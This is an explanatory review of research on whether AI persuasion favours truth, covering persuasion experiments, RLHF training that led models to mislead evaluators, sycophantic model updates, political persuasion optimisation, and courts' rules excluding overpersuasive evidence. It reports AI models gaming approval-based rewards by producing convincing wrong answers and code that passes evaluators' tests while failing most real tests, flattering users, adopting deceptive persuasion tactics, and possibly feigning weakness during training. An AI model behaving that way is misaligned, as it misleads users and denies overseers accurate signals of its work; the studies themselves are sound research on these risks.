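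This is discouraging for evaluation, since assessors most need help with questions they can't already answer. Feeling confident is not enough either. On these deliberately counterintuitive questions, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge protects people. General expertise may matter less than knowledge of the particular question. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

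The truth's advantage also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants got no argument, only a line stating that one of the two options was correct. Among people who received no feedback, these hints changed 25% of minds when they pointed to the true answer and 32% when they pointed to the false one, while conversations changed 81% and 48%, respectively. If the true answers had just looked more plausible once someone pointed them out, hints toward them should also have changed more minds. Jones and colleagues think discussion may expose contradictions and weak arguments in false positions.

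Conversation gave the truth an advantage over falsehood, but it also made the model more persuasive on both sides. At the end of that experiment, when the model argued against the correct answer each participant felt surest of, 42% changed their minds after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Letting people question the model therefore left more of them believing falsehoods than a bare assertion would have.

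### People compared with models

In the final conversations of the fourth experiment, participants serving as persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. The table converts these rates and the earlier results of Jones and colleagues into likelihood ratios. The last column gives the chance that a newly convinced listener is right if the persuader is equally likely to defend a true or a false answer.

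| Persuader | Success, true answers | Success, false answers | Likelihood ratio | Convinced listener right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all suitable conversations | 81% | 71% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Models, listener 50% confident (fitted) | 83% | 82% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Models, listener 90% confident (fitted) | 77% | 60% | 1.3 | 56% |
| GPT-5, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 55% |
| People, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 66% |

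Being convinced by a person was therefore better evidence of the truth than being convinced by GPT-5, although it was still wrong a third of the time. The comparison is shaky because GPT-5's gap fell just short of statistical significance, and a difference this large between the two gaps could be due to chance. Including first conversations also narrows the human gap, to 59% against 34%.

GPT-5 was more persuasive than people by 13 points when arguing for true answers and by 30 points when arguing for false ones. One reason may be that people are bad at deliberate deception. Human persuaders defending a false answer succeeded only 26% of the time if they had first got the question right, compared with 43% if they had originally chosen that false answer. Those defending a true answer succeeded more often if they had first got the question wrong (74%) than if they had got it right (56%). These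 four percentages are rough because they come from only 122 conversations in total.

When people argued for what they had originally thought, their truth advantage shrank to 13 points, and a convinced listener would have been right only 57% of the time. Much of the apparent protection in human conversation may therefore come from how poorly people defend claims they know to be false, and that protection would not help against someone who is honestly mistaken.

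### When both sides have money at stake

Participants in those experiments earned nothing extra for being right, so perhaps they didn't try very hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports an experiment that paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions, which included trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some quiz takers faced human persuaders, who earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, and others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. With human persuaders the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

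These apparently large truth advantages include everyone who would have given the persuader's answer anyway. A control group that took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader who said nothing would have seemed to succeed about 70% of the time with the truth and 30% with falsehoods. Accuracy relative to the control group is a better measure. Claude raised it by 12.2 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction.

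Whether truth had an advantage here depends on the measure. People answering alone would have got about 70 of every 100 answers right and 30 wrong. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, the 12.2-point rise in accuracy means Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, and the 15.1-point fall means it overturned about 22% of the right ones. By these rates, Claude was nearly twice as effective when it argued for the truth. But there were many more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct, so more than half of the answers it changed ended up wrong. The next table applies the same rough calculation to human persuaders and to a follow-up study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from late 2024.

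| Persuader | Right answers without a persuader | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Changed answers that ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 41% | 22% | 45% |
| People | 70% | 26% | 11% | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 34% | 23% | 32% |

The calculation is also approximate because the two published figures for Claude differ by about six points, even though choosing the persuader's answer when it is right should be the same as answering correctly. The DeepSeek study also used some different questions, replacing forecasts with conspiracy theories and personal finance, and had no human persuaders of its own.

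Even so, as in the results of Jones and colleagues, models had their biggest lead over people when defending falsehoods. Claude's lead was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. DeepSeek did significantly better than people only when arguing for wrong answers. Success rates near 90% leave little room for improvement, which may explain some of this pattern.

The researchers also looked for features of the writing that might explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote 70 words in a typical chat, compared with 14 for people. But when the researchers considered several features together, length did not clearly explain the difference, while Claude's greater use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did. A persuader can use those words to support any claim, true or false. This result was exploratory, and DeepSeek used such words even more than Claude but persuaded less, so sounding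 certain is at best part of the explanation.

### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

A listener who can't tell whether a single argument is sound might still learn which adviser to trust. Jones and colleagues found that people did this only when they were told the right answers. In the first experiment, which gave this feedback, a model persuaded participants in the last conversation 95% of the time if it had been right four times in a row, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

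The third experiment used questions people felt sure about and randomly assigned them to get feedback or not. With feedback, the reliable model succeeded 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable model succeeded 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, though that difference could be due to chance.

This could happen because listeners can only mark an adviser down for errors they recognize. Someone whom the model has persuaded of a falsehood thinks the model was right, so they can mistake the deception for good advice. People who resisted the model had more reason to doubt it, but Jones and colleagues suggest that they may have felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

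The design also removed a shortcut that people seem to use in ordinary life, which is to trust advisers who confidently agree with them. In earlier research on advice, this was partly how participants identified good advisers without feedback, and it works if the participants are usually right. Here the experimenters chose questions so that each participant had been wrong about half of them, and the model agreed with the participant half the time.

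In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-right model as making incorrect statements less often than the other models (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't act on this difference. In the first experiment, participants who knew from feedback that their adviser was repeatedly wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

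Quiz takers in the paid experiment seem to have learned more. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. Its success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers showed no reliable decline. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Part of this drop may be because people who were already hard to persuade would have had more such experiences, but the same comparison showed no drop with human persuaders.

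A likely reason for the difference is that the quiz takers knew more. Without help, they could answer 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, so they had more opportunities to catch Claude in a mistake. An assessor might also be able to judge a model by watching how it argues about things the assessor already knows. But those observations would only help with harder questions if the model behaved the same way on them.

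### Elections, where neither side is true

Researchers can check the claims a model makes to win a vote, even though the vote itself is neither true nor false. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations moved candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the effects in the American experiment were strongest among people who initially opposed the model's candidate, and in conversations about policy rather than personality.

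The models relied more on facts and evidence than on psychological tricks, but some of their factual claims were wrong. In all three countries, they made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the political right. The models could evidently persuade people while making false claims, but comparing the candidates can't show whether those claims helped or hurt, because the candidates and their potential supporters differed in many other ways.

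Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The inaccuracy could be a by-product of producing so many factual claims. In comments published by Science Media Centre España, a specialist points out that neither this paper nor a second one, which also has David Rand as a senior author, claims that inaccurate statements persuade better. Rand is quoted by The Good Men Project as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

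### Why the results differ

Differences in listeners' prior confidence explain a good deal of the disagreement between studies. Costello and colleagues included only people who were unsure about their theory, the group for whom Jones and colleagues would predict almost no truth advantage. If the conspiracy experiments had included people who firmly and correctly rejected a theory, the model might have had much more trouble promoting it. Costello and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that truth never helps, and the result from Jones and colleagues isn't very reassuring about people who consult a model because they don't know the answer.

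The topic matters because it affects what a listener can check. In Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, the model made about 13 concrete factual claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted five minutes. Hardly anyone could verify that many claims about a secret plot in that time. By contrast, a listener can work through a puzzle about doubling without outside information. But some true answers are harder to defend than false ones. For example, Jones and colleagues used the question of whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1. It does, but models more easily persuaded people that it doesn't.

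Interaction helps only if the listener has something to contribute. Participants in the conspiracy experiments could question the model as freely as those who discussed puzzles, but they still moved about equally towards and away from conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction. The effect also varied by theory. The difference in belief between people who heard a case for a theory and those who heard one against it was 39 points for the idea that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, and 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

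The truth advantage may also depend on the persuader's skill. A strong persuader can make a plausible case for almost any position, so it relies less on good material than a weak one does. That would explain why people had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5, and Jones and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments found a similar pattern when a single model argued alone. If so, the truth advantage could shrink further as models improve. The conspiracy results don't resolve this, because GPT-4o had no detectable truth advantage that newer models could have lost.

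The remaining explanation is that models argue better for what they believe, as Carro and colleagues found. The models believed the true answers to the reasoning questions, so this could account for the whole ten-point gap. The results for human persuaders are some evidence against this explanation. Across their conversations with people who disagreed, they defended a true answer about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%). At least among people, then, a true answer seems to have some persuasive force even when its advocate didn't believe it at first. None of these experiments tested a model that argued for a falsehood it sincerely believed.

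## Does training a model to convince people weaken the link to truth?

Training a model to win people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing without making it right more often. The experiments described so far could not show this, because they took finished models and told them which side to argue. Developers shape how models argue well before that, partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. This process doesn't directly compare answers with the truth, so errors lower the reward only when raters notice them.

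Suppose a model answers two-option questions and can put its effort into either checking its answer or polishing its explanation. In this invented example, polishing leaves more answers wrong but makes all of them more convincing:

| Where the effort goes | Answers that are right | Approval when right | Approval when wrong | Overall approval | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
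| Checking | 80% | 75% | 35% | 67% | 90% |
| Polishing | 60% | 85% | 65% | 77% | 66% |

Training on approval favours polishing, even though polishing doubles the number of wrong answers. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved by ten points. Checking would get more approval than polishing only if assessors approved fewer than 40% of the polished wrong answers.

Polishing also reduces the reward for being right. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for the model that checks, but by 20 for the model that polishes. This gain is a truth advantage, measured in approvals instead of changed minds. If it fell to zero, training on approval would no longer favor true answers.

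### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without telling the models to deceive. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether the outputs were correct, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

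For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on evaluations of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which resembled the tests people wrote.

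| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. If it had not changed and all the extra approval had gone to wrong outputs, approval and evaluators' errors would have risen equally. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approval probably went to wrong programs. In the first reading case, errors rose much more than approval, which suggests that evaluators also rejected more right answers than before.

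Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.

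Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the misleading behavior came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. The behavior was also hard to detect. A method that examines a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing when applied to this behavior.

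The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time or better tools would presumably have caught more errors. But the first reward model learned from ratings by people with no time limit, and wrong answers still became much more convincing, so more careful ratings during training may not be enough to prevent this.

Later evidence from commercial models mostly concerns flattery and agreement. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong* (Willems, 2026) recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had passed OpenAI's evaluations and done well in trials with users. OpenAI withdrew it and said that changes involving user feedback and memory may have contributed. The essay *yes boss the ai that always agrees with you is not helping* reports that Fein and colleagues (2026) found that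 most of the models they examined agreed with a user's wrong answer more than 24% of the time. Both cases suggest that approval can reward a model for leaving people's mistakes uncorrected, though neither measures how well a model convinces someone of a new falsehood.

### Optimising for political persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to make models more persuasive. In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

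To optimise for persuasion, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of two openly available Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The effect of the smaller model, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as cheap enough for actors with few resources, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

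The researchers then had a model check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations (Llama) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 points |
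| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling the larger Llama model to fabricate information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 points |

The biggest loss of accuracy came with OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. Outsiders can't see those changes, so this comparison can't show whether OpenAI had rewarded approval more heavily. Model size mattered less; the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points of persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

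Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models moved people by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, more than with any other strategy, and by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which canvassers draw out people's own experiences.

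Facts and evidence seem to have worked best because they gave people more to respond to. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. But the claims became less accurate as their number rose. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

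The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and other methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, instead of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and more than three times as many accurate claims.

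Some evidence suggests the inaccuracy is only a by-product. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion. The instruction to fabricate information didn't increase it either, but this was a weak test because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

Inaccuracy can do harm even when it is only a by-product of training for persuasion. If listeners are persuaded by the number of claims and can't tell which are inaccurate, optimising for persuasion doesn't reward accuracy. As in the election experiments, though, the researchers could measure only whether the supporting claims were accurate, not whether persuasion depended on the conclusion being true.

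### Whether persuasion by facts is good news

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford reads the same results optimistically. Models persuaded in the way people always have, by giving reasons and evidence, and this worked better than the techniques psychologists had devised. They turned out to have no secret verbal tricks for controlling people. He points out that books can also be full of lies, and that societies have lived with this for centuries. He thinks persuasion against the facts may succeed for a while, but whoever has the facts on their side will keep an advantage.

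Stafford is right that the results count against the view that voters ignore evidence, but it matters whether people respond to evidence or only to the appearance of it. A nine-minute conversation with 22 claims leaves about as little time to check each one as the conspiracy conversations did, so a false statistic may persuade as well as a true one. Even if every claim were accurate, a model could choose only those that favoured its side. Stafford himself compares the models' indifference to accuracy with the philosophical definition of bullshit, speech meant to sound right regardless of whether it is true.

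His main reply to such worries is that people will stop trusting models that mislead them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, give this some support. They had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans and argue against a mistaken belief each of them held about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made the correction 28% smaller, so distrust reduced persuasion only partly. Because the model was arguing for the truth, the warning also left people with more of their errors. General distrust weakens good arguments along with bad ones. To protect the truth, people would need to distrust models that are often wrong more than models that are usually right, and in the advice experiments they did this only when someone told them the right answers.

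The link between information and persuasion may also be less general than Stafford assumes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four newer models the information instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. It raised support by 19.6 percentage points on immigration, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade, and by 13.9 points on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, cutting its average effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Perhaps some newer models already supply about as much information as people can absorb. Whatever the reason, optimising these models for persuasion might not make them list more facts, and the loss of accuracy could be different too.

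### When persuaders compete

One experiment seems to point the other way. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared persuasion and truth as goals while keeping almost everything else the same. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and a third copy, which had not read the story, chose between the answers. The researchers changed the written instructions that told each persuader how to argue, not the model. They started with 35 instructions in seven families, such as rationality, flattery and deception.

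In the persuasion method, an instruction scored well if persuaders using it won. Each persuader argued both the right and the wrong answer, so a win for a falsehood counted as much as a win for the truth. In the truth method, a pair of instructions scored well if the third model chose the right answer. After each round, the researchers dropped the lower-scoring half of each family and had a model write new variants of the rest. In a family of deliberately bad instructions, they kept the worst instead. After 20 generations, they tested the best 15 from each method on new questions.

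*Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization* (Reedi) focuses mainly on the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. A large gap suggests that a method has adapted to the training questions without learning something that carries over. The gap was smaller when optimising for persuasion than for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. In the most extreme case, the gap was 11.7 points for truth and −2.3 for persuasion. Optimising for persuasion often produced accuracy on new questions that was as high as optimising for truth did, or higher.

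That extreme case used three training questions. With 100 questions, persuasion had the smaller gap for the smallest model (by 0.6 points) and the largest (by 3.2 points), while truth had the smaller gap for the middle one (by 1.6 points). A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since instructions that produced 55% accuracy on both sets would have no gap. In one set of runs, instructions that won more often also led to more accurate choices. But the comparison included the deliberately bad instructions, which may have made the relationship look stronger than it is among competent persuaders.

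The winning instructions are also somewhat concerning. In one run, rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Some of the successful deceptive instructions told the persuader to pose as the leading authority and to stress how many experts agreed, tactics that would work for either answer. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

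These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, because Wen's models argued alone, with nobody to point out their mistakes, while each of Reedi's persuaders faced an opponent who had read the same story. The experiment does show that rewarding correct answers is not a complete solution. If a developer has only a few questions with known answers, a model may learn to do well on those questions and little else.

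### Penalising persuasive errors

A developer could keep human approval as the reward but deduct a point, instead of adding one, whenever an assessor approves an answer that the developer can prove wrong. In the invented example at the start, checking would become more rewarding than polishing once the developer could disprove about 26% of the wrong answers that assessors approved. A larger penalty would lower that share. The penalty would also apply to honest mistakes, because it depends on whether the answer is wrong, not on what the model believes.

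This calculation assumes that the model can't predict which answers the developer can check. If it can, it may learn to check its answers in arithmetic but polish their wording in moral philosophy, where the developer could rarely penalise it. It may also learn to make errors that are harder to prove, much as the programming model learned to write faulty code that passed people's tests. Or it might only pretend to be unpersuasive during training and keep the ability to persuade for later. So it isn't clear that the penalty would reduce risk overall.

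The proposal is most likely to work if a habit learned on questions with provable answers spreads to other questions. Narrow training sometimes has broad effects. For example, models tuned to behave badly in one respect can start behaving badly in many. To test for a similar spread, a developer could keep some questions out of training that look like matters of opinion but have answers the developer can establish, then measure the model's truth advantage on them before and after training.

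## Which evidence do courts exclude because it persuades more than it proves?

A judge can exclude relevant evidence that would sway a jury much more than it should. A defendant's earlier crimes are the usual example, and an expert opinion based on a weak method is another. Courts control what lawyers may present to the jury because they cannot train lawyers to prefer the truth. The US federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have rules modelled on them.

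### The general test

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule keeps it out. The broadest of these rules is Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if "its probative value is substantially outweighed by a danger of" unfair prejudice. Probative value is how far the evidence should rationally change belief in a disputed fact. The same test applies to the danger of confusing or misleading the jury, causing delay, wasting time or needlessly repeating other evidence.

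Because the danger must "substantially" outweigh the value, courts admit evidence even when the danger is somewhat greater. The rule also gives the trial judge discretion, so an appeal court will overturn the decision only if the judge abused that discretion.

The committee that drafted Rule 403 described unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", which is often an emotional one. Evidence isn't unfair just because it damages one side. If it were, as the treatise section *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out, judges would have to exclude the most probative evidence, such as confessions. In a burglary trial, news that the defendant beats his dog might hurt him as much as a confession would, while proving nothing about the burglary.

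### The name of an earlier crime

The leading case on this balance is the US Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). After a fight involving a gunshot, federal prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault, with using a firearm in a violent crime, and with possessing a firearm despite an earlier felony conviction. For the last charge, they had to prove that he had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. His earlier conviction was for an assault that seriously injured a man. He offered to admit that he had a conviction of the required kind, so that the jury would not learn what the crime was. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge let the jury see the full record, and the jury convicted him on every charge.

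The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge should have excluded the record. The name of the crime was relevant because it helped show that Old Chief was barred from possessing guns, but his admission proved that conclusively. The ban covers nearly every felony, from possessing undersized lobsters to murder, so the jury didn't need to know which one he had committed. The name added only a suggestion that a man who had hurt someone before had probably done it again, or deserved prison anyway. That danger was greater because he was on trial for another assault.

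The Court considered whether a judge applying Rule 403 should weigh the value and danger of each piece of evidence in isolation, or should also compare it with other available proof of the same point. It preferred the comparison because otherwise a party would lose nothing by offering the most inflammatory relevant evidence first, since it could fall back on a milder version if the judge excluded it. Under the comparative approach, the judge discounts the value of risky evidence when a safer substitute is available. Here the discount left the record with almost no value to weigh against its danger.

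Defendants still generally can't keep out damaging evidence by conceding the fact it would prove. Prosecutors may usually prove a case with the evidence they choose, partly because one witness's account of a shooting can show who fired, why, and with what intent. The Court wrote that "a syllogism is not a story" and that jurors may hold an unexplained gap against the side that seems responsible for it. It also thought that concrete evidence helps jurors face the duty of sending someone to prison. These reasons don't apply to the name of an old conviction, which isn't part of the events on trial.

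By relying on the argument about jurors' sense of duty, the Court accepted some persuasive force that does not depend on guilt, because a vivid account of a crime can make jurors more willing to convict whether or not the defendant committed it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by three colleagues, denied that naming the crime was unfair. Congress had made the earlier conviction part of the offence, she argued, and people are convicted of particular crimes, not of an anonymous "felony". She objected to letting a defendant force a concession on the government, and she thought the judge could deal with any remaining harm by instructing the jury. In this trial, though, the judge told jurors not to treat the earlier conviction as evidence of guilt. Had they followed that instruction literally, they would have had to acquit Old Chief of illegal possession, because that charge required an earlier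 conviction.

### Character evidence and the burden of persuasion

Courts generally exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character when prosecutors offer it to prove guilt, so judges don't have to weigh its value against its risks in each case. Justice Robert Jackson explained why in *Michelson v. United States* (1948), which the majority in *Old Chief* quoted. Such evidence is relevant, but it has long been thought to "weigh too much with the jury and to so overpersuade them" that they prejudge the defendant. Rule 404(b) continues this tradition by barring prosecutors from using an earlier crime to argue that the defendant has a criminal character and acted on it again.

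Prosecutors may use a defendant's past crime for purposes other than showing bad character, such as proving a motive or identifying the culprit. Rule 403 then applies, and it favours admitting the evidence. Defendants can also lose the protection by presenting evidence of their own good character. Solomon Michelson, accused of bribing a tax agent, called witnesses to his good reputation. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to ask those witnesses whether they had heard about his arrest for receiving stolen goods 27 years earlier.

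Canadian courts instead put the burden on the prosecution. In *R. v. Handy* (2002), a man accused of sexual assault said the woman had consented, and prosecutors wanted his former wife to describe his violence towards her. The Supreme Court of Canada held that evidence of similar past conduct is inadmissible unless prosecutors show that its value in proving a particular issue outweighs the prejudice it may cause. They failed to show this, partly because the two women had talked beforehand and might have coordinated their accounts. The court distinguished "moral prejudice", the risk that jurors convict someone for being a bad person, from "reasoning prejudice", the risk that side disputes confuse or distract them.

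US federal courts also use a stricter test when prosecutors want to use a testifying defendant's earlier felony to suggest that the testimony is untruthful. Rule 609 lets the jury hear about a felony that did not involve dishonesty only if its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect. In May 2026, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted seven to two to recommend making this test stricter still. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts have misapplied the present test by admitting convictions that resemble the crime on trial or are otherwise inflammatory.

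| Test | Evidence it covers | When the jury hears it | If value and danger are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 403 | Relevant evidence in general | Unless danger substantially outweighs value | Admitted |
| US Rule 609, present test | Felonies without dishonesty, used against a defendant who testifies | Only if value outweighs danger | Excluded |
| US Rule 609, proposed test | The same felonies | Only if value substantially outweighs danger | Excluded |
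| *R. v. Handy* | Similar past conduct of a defendant in Canada | Only if prosecutors show that value outweighs danger | Excluded |

The default matters most when a judge can't tell whether evidence is more useful or more dangerous. Lewis (1989), in *Proof and Prejudice*, argues that Rule 403 has the wrong default for criminal trials. The Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and in Lewis's view a rule that admits evidence more dangerous than useful raises the risk of convicting innocent people. This argument is strong for prosecution evidence but weaker for defense evidence, because excluding defense evidence can also lead to a wrongful conviction.

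### How overweighting works

Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, used Bayes' rule to describe how a perfectly rational juror would treat evidence. The juror would multiply the odds of guilt by the evidence's likelihood ratio. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, then learns that the culprit left type A blood at the scene. The defendant has type A blood, as do half of the possible suspects. The blood was certain to be type A if the defendant is guilty, but had only a one-half chance of being type A if someone else did it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and the juror's belief in guilt should rise from 50% to 67%.

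Evidence with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant because it should not change the odds. Lempert imagined a town where one voter in ten supports the liberal candidate and liberals are no more likely than anyone else to commit the crime. Learning that the defendant is a liberal might anger a conservative jury, but it would not help show whether he was guilty. If the anger helped to convict him, the evidence's effect would be truth-neutral, since it would work just as well against an innocent liberal.

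More often the evidence proves something, but the jury overestimates how much. Lempert called this an "estimation problem". If jurors treat the blood evidence as worth 10 instead of 2, their belief in guilt rises to 91%. The size of the mistake matters less when the evidence is very strong, as the next table shows for jurors who start at 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio the jury uses | Belief the evidence justifies | Jury's belief with the evidence | Jury's belief without it |
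|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 67% | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 50% |

In the last row, the jury exaggerates the evidence tenfold but would usually reach the same verdict if it weighed the evidence correctly. Excluding the evidence would do far more harm than letting the jury exaggerate it. Lempert concluded that judges should rarely, if ever, exclude strong evidence just because a jury may give it too much weight. He preferred to give jurors the information they need to weigh it properly. For example, a juror who thinks heroin addiction is much more common among violent offenders than among other people might change their mind after seeing the actual rates. When nobody knows the rates, he thought it made sense to keep evidence of addiction from the jury, because no one can tell whether it suggests guilt or innocence.

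Jurors sometimes misjudge evidence because they answer a slightly different question from the one in front of them. Suppose a defendant pleads guilty, withdraws the plea with the court's permission, and goes to trial. Jurors who heard about the plea might think that half of guilty people would plead guilty and only one innocent person in a thousand would, which makes a guilty plea 500 times as likely from a guilty person as from an innocent one. But the evidence is a guilty plea that was later withdrawn. If 2% of the guilty people who plead guilty later withdraw, compared with 80% of the innocent ones, the ratio falls to 12.5. These numbers are invented, but Lempert used the same reasoning to defend the federal rule that excludes withdrawn pleas. He pointed out that the significance of the withdrawal had been missed even in a respected treatise.

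Courts often call overweighting "prejudice", but Lempert reserved that word for evidence's effect on how much jurors would regret a wrong verdict. A juror who would regret convicting an innocent person ten times as much as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the defendant seems evil, the juror might regret a wrongful conviction only five times as much, and the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%. A juror who is 87% sure of guilt would then convict a defendant who seems evil and acquit one who doesn't, on the same evidence.

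Evidence of an earlier crime can bias jurors in two ways. They may overestimate the chance that someone with a record offended again, and they may also worry less about convicting a bad person by mistake. The second effect resembles flattery that makes an assessor readier to accept any claim, because it lowers the standard of proof without adding any proof. Correct statistics about reoffending could help with the first effect but not the second.

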